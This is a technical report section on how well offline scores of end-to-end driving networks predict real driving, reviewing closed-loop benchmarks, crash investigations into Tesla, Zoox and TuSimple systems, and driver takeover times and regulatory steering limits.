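In the Passat tests by Lambertenghi and colleagues, offline error and failure were moderately correlated, but the car completed its route under three camera disturbances, each at full strength, that had produced an average squared error between 0.5 and 1 radians² offline. A squared error of 0.5 radians² corresponds to about 40° at the steering wheel, or 2.5° at the road wheels with a steering ratio of 16. Held steadily at 20 km/h, an error of that size would move the car a metre sideways in two seconds. The errors on the street must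 therefore have been brief, alternated in sign or prompted corrections.

In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (2025), a network that labels every pixel of a road scene scored 0.66 offline without added image noise and 0.41–0.50 with it. With the same kinds of noise, separate lane-keeping software completed 86–100% of its drives in two simulators. These are different systems, so this is only a hint that noise can do more harm to offline scores than to driving. Even in successful drives, one kind of noise raised a measure of steering jitter from about 3% to 45%.

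Several differences could explain why Ul Haq and colleagues saw almost no harmless offline failures:

- **The pass mark.** The undisturbed Passat network averaged 1.18 m from its reference path. By the one-metre limit of the simulated tests, it would have failed on a clear day with nothing wrong with its images.
- **Familiar roads.** The Passat network had learned from 150 drives on the same street. The Udacity networks had learned from real video and then drove in a simulator, on roads they had never seen, so they were probably much worse at steering back.
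- **Speed.** The same wheel angle produces 2.25 times as much sideways acceleration at 30 km/h as at 20 km/h.
- **The recording.** The offline images covered the whole street, but the camera tests started 70 m further along. Errors in the first stretch could raise the offline score without affecting the drive.
- **Acceptable alternatives.** As Guan and colleagues point out, offline scores often penalise a valid choice that differs from the human driver's, such as leaving a little more room beside a parked car.

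The pass mark and the familiar street seem the most important. Nobody has repeated either experiment while changing just one of these conditions.

### Does a path score do better?

For models that output a path, error is usually measured as the average distance in metres between the planned points and the human driver's path. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used published results for seven such models to compare this distance with the driving score in Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in CARLA. The rank correlation was −0.36, where −1 would mean that a smaller path error always went with better driving. With seven models, this could easily be chance. They also cite earlier work in which a small network given only the car's speed and acceleration, with no images, matched the best path errors of its time on nuScenes, a collection of 1,000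 recorded drives of 20 seconds each. Cars mostly continue their current motion, so a model can score well on ordinary recordings without seeing the road.

*GraphWorld* (Song, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports results much like those from 2018. Two versions of the model, built on different base models, both had an average path error of 0.81 m, but one completed 44% of the Bench2Drive routes and the other 23%.

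NAVSIM tries to avoid this problem by scoring what would happen if the car followed its plan for four seconds:

score = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

NC measures whether the car avoids collisions that would be its fault, DAC measures whether it stays on the drivable area, and TTC measures whether it keeps enough time before a possible collision. C measures comfort, and EP measures progress along the route. A plan that causes a crash or leaves the road loses most or all of its score, even if it does well on comfort and progress.

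The NAVSIM score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the Bench2Drive driving score across eight models, which is much better than path error. The driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties, such as 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for driving too slowly, so it is not a crash rate. Of the parts of the NAVSIM score, progress had the highest correlation with the driving score, at 0.83, and avoiding collisions had the lowest that Wang and colleagues report, at 0.45. All eight models scored above 97% on avoiding collisions, so there was little variation to correlate. The 0.90 correlation is evidence that NAVSIM can rank current models by overall driving, but much weaker evidence that it can rank them by how often they crash.

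In NAVSIM, too, the model's plan never changes the images it receives next. For that reason, "open-loop", another term for offline, describes NAVSIM better than "closed-loop". Wang and colleagues and Gao and colleagues treat it as open-loop, while *GraphWorld* calls it closed-loop.

The gap was much larger in Gao and colleagues' November 2026 study of turns, where models planned well on NAVSIM but often failed when they drove. The study uses 269 turns in three simulators. In one simulator, each turn has eight slightly different starts, shifted by up to half a metre or rotated by up to 3°. Most models passed from some starts and failed from others on between 23% and 41% of the turns.

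The car's approach to the junction did not predict which starts would fail. Ten metres before the junction, the heading in four out of five starts was within 2° of those that passed, yet two in five of these close starts failed. When the group paired a failing start with a passing one, the failing car's heading was further off in about half of the pairs before the junction, but in 82% of them five metres past the junction's entry. Images recorded during a human driver's turn don't include the positions where the failing and passing drives separate.

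A single closed-loop score can also mislead, because results depend on the simulator. One model passed 68% of turns in one simulator and 9% in another. For five of the seven models compared, the developers had trained on one of the simulators or reported results for it. These models averaged 64% in that simulator and 36% elsewhere. *LaWanle*'s results are therefore better evidence that offline scores overestimate how well models turn than of how often any model would fail on a real road.

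### The other car was in plain view

A model that detects other vehicles well can still drive unsafely. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, October 2026) reports tests of two planning models in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulator that stages near-collisions with stationary, oncoming and crossing vehicles. SparseDrive collided in 28.0% of the tests and DiffusionDrive in 37.5%. On ordinary nuScenes recordings, both had collision rates below 0.1%, and DiffusionDrive's was slightly lower.

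The group counted the other vehicle as detected if the model picked it up at least 50% of the time when it was 5–35 m away. By this measure, SparseDrive had detected the other vehicle in 95.8% of its collisions and DiffusionDrive in 95.9%. Raising the threshold to 70% lowered these figures only to 92.5% and 89.3%.

Seyam and colleagues conclude that faulty planning, not perception, caused the collisions. That is probably right for most of them, although a model can detect a car and still misjudge its speed or direction. The group did not degrade the images, so the result is weak evidence about driving in fog or glare. Bad weather could make missed vehicles much more common.

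The planning part of each model was then retrained on a mix of ordinary recordings and 50 artificial scenes designed to make that model crash. The collision rate fell from 28.0% to 12.2% for SparseDrive and from 37.5% to 19.2% for DiffusionDrive, with the rest of each model unchanged. But average path error on nuScenes rose slightly, from 0.61 to 0.67 m for SparseDrive and from 0.57 to 0.58 m for DiffusionDrive. Someone choosing the version with the lower average error would therefore have kept the original models, which crashed about twice as often.

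Collision rates measured on recorded images can also fail to predict crashes. Training DiffusionDrive on a different set of artificial scenes cut its collision rate from 1.67% to 0.63% in an offline test with dangerous traffic. But when it drove in the NeuroNCAP simulator, it collided in 38.8% of tests, about as often as before.

Average error may still help a developer compare versions of one design. According to Wang and colleagues, a Waymo team found that offline error and closed-loop failures fell together in a regular way as it gave one family of models more data and computing power. The relation did not hold between different designs.

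### What can a weather score establish?

Many current claims about driving in bad weather come from offline tests such as nuScenes-C. This benchmark applies 27 kinds of artificial disturbance, each at five strengths, to the nuScenes validation recordings. *GraphWorld* uses its snow, rain and fog to compare four models. The table gives the average share of plans, in percent, that would hit another road user within three seconds:

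| Model | Clean | Snow | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| MomAD | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| GraphWorld | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

These results do show that the artificial weather made every model's plans worse, even from positions a human driver had chosen. They also show differences between the models that don't appear with clean images. In fog, SparseDrive's collision rate rose more than fourfold, while the other three models' rates roughly doubled.

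Smaller differences mean little. The validation set has about 5,100 usable moments, so the difference between 0.17% and 0.19% is roughly one plan. Many of those moments are also only half a second apart in the same drive, so they are not independent tests.

The scores also don't show whether a car would stay in its lane. The collision rate counts only overlaps with other road users, so a plan that runs off an empty road into a tree would not raise it. Every plan starts from the human driver's position, so a drift caused by fog never builds up. The recorded traffic does not react, and the test doesn't include a wet road or a delay in the steering.

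For the same reasons, 0.17% is not a crash rate per drive or per kilometre, and the models may rank differently on the road. DiffusionDrive had half SparseDrive's collision rate in the fog test but collided more often than SparseDrive in NeuroNCAP, which had no added fog. Either model could be the safer one in real fog.

A weather score is most useful for deciding what to test next. In the Passat study, the camera disturbances with the largest offline errors all caused failures on the street, so a condition that sharply lowers an offline score is worth testing first. But some disturbances with small errors also caused failures, which an offline test alone would have missed.

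## What do real crashes show?

In the best-documented case, a Tesla's lane-keeping system steered the car towards a concrete barrier on a clear, dry morning. Investigators could establish the system's commands, the road and weather conditions, and the driver's actions. For most later crashes, the steering data are not public. None of the cases below proves that rain, fog or glare caused a wrong steering angle.

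### Mountain View, 2018

On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X was driving south on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, with Autopilot switched on. Autopilot was a Level 2 system that combined adaptive cruise control with Autosteer, which steered to keep the car in its lane. An exit lane ran to the car's left. The two lanes were separated by a gore, the paved triangle between an exit and the main road, which ended at a concrete barrier. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last ten seconds before the crash from a memory card in the car. The table is based on NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020).

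| Time before impact | Distance left | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 6 s | – | The car follows another at 64–66 mph, about 25 m behind it |
| 5.9 s | 171 m | Autosteer turns the steering wheel 5.6° to the left |
| 3.9 s | 114 m | The car is in the middle of the gore, no longer detects a car ahead, and accelerates towards its set speed of 75 mph |
| 0 s | 0 m | The car hits the crash cushion in front of the barrier at 71 mph |

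The driver died. After the car steered left, he did not brake, and Autosteer detected no force from his hands on the wheel before the impact. The car gave no warning because Tesla had designed the collision warning system to detect vehicles, not crash cushions.

The wrong angle was small, 5.6° at the steering wheel, which is 0.35° at the road wheels with a steering ratio of 16. Held for two seconds at that speed, it would move a car with a 3 m wheelbase about 3.2 m sideways, ignoring understeer. The middle of the gore was about 3 m from the middle of the lane, if the gore widened evenly. Two seconds of this error would add less than 0.01° to the mean absolute error at the steering wheel over the 28-minute trip.

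It is less clear why Autosteer turned left. It predicted the path of the lane from the lane markings it detected. The line between the car's lane and the gore was worn and faded, while the line on the far side of the gore was easier to see. Autosteer began to steer left about 21 m after the two lines parted. Tesla's engineers suspected that it briefly lost its prediction of the lane line, detected the stronger line on the left, or both.

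The sun was 6° to the left of the camera's direction and 26.5° above the horizon. NTSB investigators drove the same stretch four days later at about the same time of day. They noticed only minor glare and could see the lines clearly. They could not determine how the sunlight had affected the camera, and the NTSB states that the exact reason for the steering movement is unknown.

The car had apparently made the same mistake before. Four days before the crash, the driver wrote to a friend that Autopilot had nearly taken him into the median "again". In 15 days of driving data, the NTSB found two similar left steers, on 27 February and 19 March, which seemed to be near the same gore. Both times, the driver's hands were on the wheel and he steered back within two seconds. This suggests that the location played a part, as in the Passat study, where very different disturbances led to failures at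 the same spots. But the error did not happen every morning, even though the worn line was always there, so something that varied, such as light, traffic or the car's position, probably contributed too.

Human drivers had also hit the crash cushion, at least five times in the previous three years. One of them crushed it 11 days before the Tesla crash, and nobody had replaced it. The NTSB concluded that the Tesla driver would most likely have survived with a working cushion.

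The NTSB lists Autopilot's steering and the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause of the crash. It attributes his failure to respond to overreliance on Autopilot and probable distraction by a phone game. The game was open on his phone and data use was consistent with playing, but the records do not show whether he was holding the phone. The steering command is well established, but the reason Autopilot gave the wrong command is an informed guess. Autosteer, as the NTSB describes it, was not an end-to-end driving model, so the crash shows how a misjudged lane can lead to a wrong steering angle but not how often an end-to-end model would make the same mistake.

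The same publication reviews three other crashes with Autopilot active. In each, the car stayed in its lane but failed to stop for a vehicle in its path. In two Florida crashes, the cars drove under semitrailers crossing the road. In Culver City, California, a Tesla hit a parked fire truck after the car ahead changed lanes to go around it.

### A bad plan and an old command

A car can also cross a lane line because it accurately follows a bad plan. On 26 August 2025, a Zoox robotaxi made a wide right turn, went partly into the opposing lane and stopped in front of oncoming traffic. By 5 December, Zoox had found 62 cases of its vehicles crossing a lane line unnecessarily at or near intersections, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025). None led to a collision. The recall covered 332 vehicles, some driverless and some with test drivers. By 19 December, Zoox had updated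 the software on all the recalled vehicles in use.

In its recall filing, Zoox gives three kinds of cause: mislabelled double-parked vehicles, unexpected changes of route, and poorly executed attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic. Only the mislabelling is clearly a perception error, and Zoox does not attribute it to a neural network or to bad weather. Zoox also doesn't say how many of the 62 cases had each cause. In most cases the wheels probably went where the software intended, so the recall is better evidence about planning than about wrong steering angles.

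On 6 April 2022, an automated TuSimple truck suddenly veered left at 65 mph on a highway in Tucson, Arizona, because of a fault in ordinary software. Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Looks into TuSimple Accident* (2022) quotes the company telling NHTSA that the driver and a test engineer had tried to engage the driving system before its computer had been initialised. The Wall Street Journal, citing an internal TuSimple document, reported that the truck carried out a left-turn command that the system should have erased. The command was two and a half minutes old, and a truck at 65 mph travels more than 4 km in that time.

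The safety driver took over the steering, but the truck's left front corner still touched a concrete barrier, scuffing a tyre and damaging a radar unit. According to Elkins, TuSimple later said that the federal truck regulator had closed its investigation without penalties and that NHTSA had declined to open one.

The old command may have been correct when the system computed it. Training a network on more fog or glare would not have prevented the swerve, because the command did not depend on what the cameras were recording at the time. TuSimple blamed human error. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University called this misleading and listed three common safeguards that would have prevented the crash:

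- The system should not engage when it isn't working properly.
- The truck should not respond to commands that are even a couple of hundredths of a second old.
- The system should never allow such a sharp turn at 65 mph.

The first two safeguards would do little against a network that misreads a foggy image, since its wrong command is recent and comes from a working computer. A limit on sharp turns could stop a large error from either source. It would probably not have blocked the Tesla's steering command in Mountain View, because a limit low enough to reject 0.35° at the road wheels would also prevent many normal manoeuvres.

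### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Teslas using Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Level 2 system that relies only on cameras to detect the road ahead. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes after cars entered areas of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, the car struck and killed a pedestrian. By 18 March 2026, NHTSA had counted nine crashes, with one death and one injury. It then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation. The analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million when the investigation opened (NHTSA, 2026).

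The alleged defect concerns warnings more than steering. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it introduced what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, software meant to detect when camera images become too poor and alert the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired visibility, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both.

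Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. This is good evidence that poor visibility impaired the system's perception, but it does not prove that FSD steered wrongly. A car that fails to detect the vehicle ahead can hit it without leaving its lane, as in Culver City. Images too poor to show a vehicle may also hide a lane edge, so steering errors in the same conditions are plausible, but NHTSA does not report any.

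Tesla began to develop an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported a fatal November 2023 crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In April 2025, Tesla said that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates degradation from glare. When NHTSA upgraded its investigation, it did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

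On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by 12 August. The agency asked how long the software takes to recognise fog or glare, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how far away it can detect objects in clear air, fog, smoke and direct sun. It also asked why Tesla changed an alert about degraded FSD from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime, and requested all material related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us".

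NHTSA also wants to know how Tesla reduced false alarms and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether this made the software miss more real hazards. Raising the alert threshold normally reduces false alarms but also delays or suppresses some justified ones.

The investigation covers fewer kinds of bad weather than its title suggests. For the July requests, NHTSA defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear, and notes that wipers and headlights may clear general rain and darkness. A crash in ordinary rain could fall outside this definition even if the rain caused a wrong steering angle.

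NHTSA had apparently not published an outcome of its investigation into FSD crashes in low visibility by early December 2026. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an AI-generated article dated 5 December, still describes an investigation of nine crashes and about 3.2 million vehicles. On its own, the article is weak evidence that the case remains open.

NHTSA's separate investigation of traffic violations with FSD engaged, which it opened with 58 incidents, is more relevant to steering. But a car can enter the wrong lane because of a planning error even in perfect visibility, so these incidents do not show how weather affects the steering angle.

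### Deaths after cars left the road

On the morning of 22 August 2026, a Tesla Model Y ran off the left side of Route 55 in Vineland, New Jersey. It crossed the grass median, hit a tree and struck an oncoming SUV, killing its driver. Police said the Tesla's driver had lost control. Tesla's report to NHTSA marks driver assistance as "Verified Engaged" (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*).

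The two accounts can both be true. The system may have steered the car off the road, or the driver may have overridden it, either to correct a wrong command or for an unrelated reason, and then lost control. A burst tyre could also produce the same path.

Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* had matched nine fatal crashes to Tesla's filings by 15 October 2026. In four of them, the car left the road:

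| Place | What the car hit | Police account | Tesla's filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vineland, New Jersey | Tree, then oncoming SUV | Driver lost control | Verified engaged |
| Vinemont, Alabama | Two trees | Single-vehicle crash | Verified engaged, 55 mph |
| Pattonsburg, Missouri | Guardrail | Driver veered off the road | Reported engaged, 73 mph |
| Clute, Texas | Pool in a park | Possible medical episode | Verified engaged, 104 mph |

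Electrek compared the place, month, vehicle, time and outcome in each filing with news and police accounts, and checked that no other crash that month matched. This seems a sound way to identify a crash, but not to determine its cause. In almost all its filings, Tesla redacts the description of the crash, the software version and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area. Without the software version, it is also hard to tell whether the car was using Autopilot or FSD.

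The reporting rule applies if a Level 2 system was engaged within 30 seconds of the impact. At 73 mph, a car travels almost a kilometre in that time, so a driver could take over and make their own mistake before the crash. The driver may also have been controlling the speed at Clute. According to the NTSB, Autopilot in 2018 would not drive faster than 90 mph unless the driver pressed the accelerator. If a similar limit still applied, someone was probably pressing the accelerator at 104 mph.

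Knowing that a self-driving system was engaged is not enough to establish that it caused a crash, as a case in Texas shows. In June 2026, a Tesla ran into a house and killed a woman inside. Federal investigators later said that the driver had pressed the accelerator fully, according to the Associated Press article *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) describes this as an override of Full Self-Driving. The pedal data explain the car's speed, but investigators would need separate steering data to establish what turned the wheels.

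In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further deaths for which the public has only redacted federal records. These deaths are a good reason to obtain the steering data, but they are not yet evidence of wrong steering angles.

### What data would settle the cause?

To find out what steered a car, investigators need several records on the same clock:

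- the steering angle that the software commanded and the angle that the wheels reached
- the force the driver applied to the steering wheel, and the positions of both pedals
- when the system was engaged, and every alert it gave
- the camera images and the path that the software planned from them
- the exact software version

If the wheels did not follow the steering command, the steering hardware may have failed. If they followed a wrong command while the driver applied no force to the steering wheel, the software steered the car. In the Mountain View crash, the NTSB had enough data on the commands, the wheels and the driver's force to conclude that the software steered the car, even though fire and crash damage prevented a proper inspection of the steering hardware.

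To show that weather caused the wrong command, engineers could run the same software on the recorded images and on clear images of the same place, then compare the steering angles. The clear images would have to be taken from nearly the same position in the lane. Data from other cars that passed the spot in good weather would also help.

In its July letter, NHTSA asked for much of this material for each relevant crash, including video, event-recorder data, logs from the car's internal network and images of the planned path. The agency may therefore be able to determine what steered some of the cars, even if the public never sees the data.

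For some crashes, the data may not exist. The NTSB found in 2020 that most event data recorders did not store when a driving system was active, and that no rule required them to. In 2017 it had asked federal regulators to define the necessary data and require new cars to record them, and it rated their response unacceptable. A violent crash can also disable the equipment that sends data to the manufacturer. Senator Markey's office wrote to NHTSA that Tesla's automated reporting system receives nothing in that case, so the dataset may undercount some of the most serious crashes.

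### Why crash counts give no rate

NHTSA has counted nine crashes in reduced visibility, such as fog, but has published no mileage for those conditions, so the number of crashes per mile can't be calculated from its published figures. As hypothetical examples, the rate would be 0.9 crashes per million miles if the cars had driven 10 million miles in those conditions with FSD engaged, and 0.009 if they had driven a billion.

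The share of crashes that happen in bad weather does not show whether bad weather is more dangerous unless we also know the share of miles driven in it. Suppose 5% of a system's crashes happen in bad weather. If 2% of its miles are driven in bad weather, its crash rate there is about 2.6 times its rate in good weather. If 10% are, its crash rate in bad weather is about half its rate in good weather.

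The July letter asks Tesla for monthly mileage by vehicle model and driving mode, but not by weather. Those figures could be used to calculate an overall crash rate for FSD, but not its crash rate in fog or glare. Tesla could probably estimate the mileage in those conditions by matching its driving logs to weather records and calculating the sun's position relative to each car's direction of travel. A fair comparison with human drivers would also require their crash rate on similar roads in the same conditions.

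The number of crashes is uncertain too. Tesla told NHTSA that it could not identify relevant crashes consistently because of limitations in its data and labelling, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. The count is also small enough for chance to matter. If crashes occur independently, a count of nine is compatible with an expected number of roughly 4 to 17 for the same driving.

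Crash totals are also a poor way to compare companies. Tesla accounts for about 85% of all Level 2 crash reports, nearly 4,000 crashes, but Electrek believes that Tesla's customers also drive the most miles with such systems. TuSimple contrasted its one incident in 7.2 million miles of testing with more than 500,000 crashes a year involving large trucks. A fair comparison would include the mileage of those trucks and account for the safety drivers who corrected TuSimple's vehicles.

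Crash counts also leave out steering errors that drivers correct in time. The NTSB found two earlier leftward steering errors in the Mountain View driver's data. Neither caused a crash, and investigators identified them only after a third had killed him. Manufacturers could learn more about steering errors by counting drivers' corrections per mile in each kind of weather, provided they separate these corrections from routine takeovers.

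## Can the driver or the car catch a wrong angle in time?

An alert driver can catch most slow drifts, but at motorway speed even a small steering error leaves little more than a second to react, and a large one leaves too little time for any driver. The car's safeguards work better against a sudden swerve than against a sustained bias, which is probably the more common error in fog or low sun.

### From the first wrong command to the lane edge

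The driver or the car has to detect the error, decide to act and turn the wheels back, and then the car has to respond. At first there is almost nothing to detect. At 108 km/h, a 0.3° error at the road wheels puts the car 20 cm off its line and 1.5° off the lane direction after half a second.

The table applies the offset formula to the same example car, centred in a 3.5 m lane on a straight road. The last column assumes a firm correction that immediately accelerates the car sideways at 3 m/s² in the opposite direction.

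| Speed | Error at the road wheels | Car reaches the line after | Latest moment for a firm correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 0.1° | 3.5 s | 3.4 s |
| 50 km/h | 0.3° | 2.0 s | 1.9 s |
| 50 km/h | 1° | 1.1 s | 0.9 s |
| 108 km/h | 0.1° | 1.6 s | 1.5 s |
| 108 km/h | 0.3° | 0.9 s | 0.7 s |
| 108 km/h | 1° | 0.5 s | 0.3 s |

At 108 km/h, understeer could lengthen the time before the car crosses the lane line by about half. But any correction is delayed, because the driver's hands, the steering motor and the tyres each take a few tenths of a second to respond.

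### What drivers did when the steering failed silently

In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) tested how drivers respond to a steering failure that the car does not announce. Twenty staff and students of the University of Leeds, aged 20 to 32, supervised a simulated car that steered itself round a bend at 18 mph on a road 3 m wide. They kept their hands loosely on the moving steering wheel. Some seconds into each 15-second trial, the car's turning rate shifted by a constant amount, which is almost exactly a sustained bias. The driver had to notice the shift, pull a paddle behind the wheel and steer.

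The bias varied from trial to trial, and if the driver had not responded, the car would have left the road after 2.2 to 19.5 seconds. For the example car, the four biases the group repeated most often correspond to road-wheel errors of about 2.2°, 0.45°, 0.2° and 0.1°. Each driver completed 192 trials, half of them while listening for target letters in a stream of spoken letters.

The drivers did well. They left the road in only nine trials, or 0.25%. But they responded later when the drift was slower, and the group fitted a line to this:

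time left at takeover = 0.33 s + 0.36 × time available at the start

With 2.2 seconds available, a typical driver took over after 1.1 seconds and had 1.1 seconds left. With 4.7 seconds available, the driver took over after 2.7 seconds and had 2.0 seconds left. Mole and colleagues suggest that drivers may add up what they see over time, so they take longer to respond to a small error.

Their measure treats the car as a point, so it counts the car as out of the lane only when half of it is over the lane marking. For the example car, the fitted line gives a typical response time of 1.3 seconds for a 0.1° error at 108 km/h. At 50 km/h, it gives 3.2 seconds for 0.1° and 1.7 seconds for 0.3°. Each response comes 0.1 to 0.2 seconds before the latest moment in the table. In the experiment, drivers needed another 0.64 seconds on average to reach their largest steering angle, so a typical driver would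 probably put a wheel slightly over the lane marking. The larger errors at 108 km/h leave less time than any the group tested.

The group also used its model to predict what happens when a car in a bend stops turning and goes straight. If the car is treated as a point, it leaves its lane after 1.6 seconds on a rural road with a 500 m radius at 60 mph, and after 2.7 seconds on a motorway with a 2,000 m radius at 70 mph. If the width of the example car is included, its side reaches the line after 1.0 seconds on the rural road and 1.7 seconds on the motorway. When 2 seconds are available, the model predicts that 1.3% of failures end outside the lane.

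That is close to a best case, because the drivers expected failures, met dozens of them, and had no traffic or scenery to look at. In other research, being unprepared delayed drivers by roughly one second, although in those cases the car requested the takeover. With a one-second delay added to the model, the car leaves its lane in more than 75% of failures on both roads. The simulator's lack of motion and engine sound may have slowed the drivers somewhat, but it seems unlikely to have slowed them by a whole second.

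Choosing better drivers would not solve the problem. About 61% of the variation in predicted responses was between trials by the same driver, and 35% was between drivers. The Mountain View driver, for example, corrected two earlier errors but not the third.

Experiments on silent steering failures are still scarce. Safe-D (2021), a US university research programme, called silent failures a research gap and ran its own simulator experiment. *How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures?* (Mole and colleagues, 2019) studied cruise control that silently stops reacting to the car ahead, so drivers had to brake, not steer. It reported that the drivers reacted more slowly than in manual driving, and also more slowly when the situation was less urgent.

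### Distraction, hands and weather

The listening task left the drivers' eyes and hands free, but still slowed their response by 0.19 seconds on average and made their first steering movement about 12% smaller at the same level of urgency. With 2 seconds available, these small changes raise the predicted share of lane exits from 1.3% to 4.4%, because a late response already leaves little time to spare. Looking at a phone should be worse, since a driver who isn't watching the road has to look up before noticing a drift. Taking the hands off the wheel adds the time needed to grasp it, which the Leeds experiment did not measure.

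Fog and darkness hide the cues that drivers use to notice a drift, such as the lane edges ahead and the direction of the road. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* gives some evidence on how fog changes drivers' responses. In its simulator, drivers took over control while following another vehicle. When that vehicle held a steady 80 km/h, braking was most common in fog with a two-second gap (37% of drivers), and accelerating was most common in clear weather with a four-second gap (77%). Braking is sensible when something may be hidden ahead, but it does not correct a wrong steering angle and uses up tire grip.

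Bad weather can therefore make the network steer wrongly more often and make the driver miss more of its errors. Suppose fog makes harmful steering errors ten times as frequent and triples the share that drivers miss. Uncorrected errors then become 30 times as frequent. A developer who tests the network in fog but the drivers in clear weather would expect only a tenfold increase. There seems to be no published experiment in which fog both caused the steering error and made it harder for the driver to see.

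### Limits on how sharply the car can turn

The simplest technical barrier is a limit on the command itself. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN body that writes vehicle rules for Europe and many other countries, covers Level 2 systems. For passenger cars, it sets two limits on ordinary lane keeping:

- The sideways acceleration up to which the system must hold its lane, a value the manufacturer chooses, may not exceed 3 m/s². A system may go higher if, among other conditions, it informs the driver and keeps to the speed limit.
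- Sideways jerk, the rate at which that acceleration changes, may not exceed 5 m/s³ on average over any half second.

UN Regulation 79, which covers simpler lane-keeping systems, has the same two figures in the version that the Australian Department of Infrastructure published with a draft national rule. It also allows the acceleration to exceed the limit briefly, up to 3.3 m/s².

The jerk limit effectively limits the steering rate, and more tightly at higher speeds. For the example car, 5 m/s³ corresponds to a road-wheel steering rate of 4.5° per second at 50 km/h, but only 1° per second at 108 km/h. A developer can enforce both limits in a small, conventional program between the network and the steering motor, so that they hold whatever the network outputs.

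Such a limiter makes a spike almost harmless. If jerk never exceeds 5 m/s³, a wrong command that lasts one frame moves the car about a centimetre over the next two seconds. The limiter also slows a swerve. The sharpest error within both limits takes the example car from the lane centre to the line in 0.9 seconds at any speed, compared with 0.5 seconds for an unlimited 1° error at 108 km/h. The legal text is slightly weaker because it limits average jerk over half a second, which still allows a sudden 2.5 m/s² step in acceleration that takes the car to the line in about 0.7 seconds.

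Limits on lateral acceleration and jerk do not stop a sustained bias, and they would not have stopped the Mountain View command. The example car's 1.85-second drift needs only about an eighth of the permitted acceleration. The limits do not stop a slow oscillation either. A weave that takes four seconds per cycle and peaks at 3 m/s² of lateral acceleration has a peak jerk of 4.7 m/s³, yet it swings the car 1.2 m to each side.

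In a bend, the acceleration limit fails for a different reason. If the network stops turning the car, the car runs straight on and its sideways acceleration falls to zero, which no upper limit can prevent. A limiter also further delays a steering command that is already late, as happened when the Corolla in *DrivingBench* ran wide.

### Can the driver overrule the system?

Both regulations require that a driver be able to override the steering with a force of no more than 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag. Driver override is the main defence against a slow bias in a supervised car. It also works against slow weaving, and against a late command if the driver sees the bend in time. It doesn't help with a spike, which is over before anyone can react, and it helps little with a large error at high speed.

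The driver's correction can also be dangerous. In the Leeds experiment, at 18 mph (29 km/h), drivers with one second left turned the wheel by about 36°, and the fitted curve gives about 64° with half a second left. With a steering ratio of 16, turning the wheel by 36° at 108 km/h would require about 12 m/s² of sideways acceleration, more than ordinary tyres can provide even on dry asphalt. Most drivers steer more gently at high speed, but a startled driver might still turn the wheel that far.

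Override also depends on the driver being ready, and the rules for keeping drivers ready act more slowly than steering errors do. Under UNECE's regulation, the system must prompt the driver to look at the road after they have looked away for at most 5 seconds. It must prompt them to hold the wheel after 5 seconds with their hands off it, or up to 10 if it can confirm that they are watching the road. Regulation 79, in the version above, allows 15 seconds without hands on the wheel before a visual warning and 30 seconds before an audible one. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists later amendments to Regulation 79, including one in September 2024 that separated its scope from that of Regulation 171.

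At 108 km/h, a car covers 150 m in 5 seconds, so a driver can look away long enough to miss an entire lane departure without triggering a warning. These warnings make the driver more likely to be watching when an error occurs, but they are not designed to respond to the error itself.

### A second check of the path

A separate program can check the network's output against other sensors' measurements of the road. If the output is a path, the program can reject it before the car starts to follow it. If the output is only an angle, the program has to predict where that angle leads or wait until the car has moved.

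Waiting for the car to drift before intervening uses up much of the time available for a correction. If the check can measure the car's position in its lane well enough to intervene at an offset of 0.3 m, a 0.3° error at 108 km/h triggers it after 0.6 seconds, just before the latest moment for a firm correction. At 50 km/h, the same error triggers it after 1.3 seconds, with more than half a second left before that moment. This check is the barrier best suited to a sustained bias, and it can also catch growing oscillations and cars that run wide. It can safely ignore a short spike that never moves the car far.

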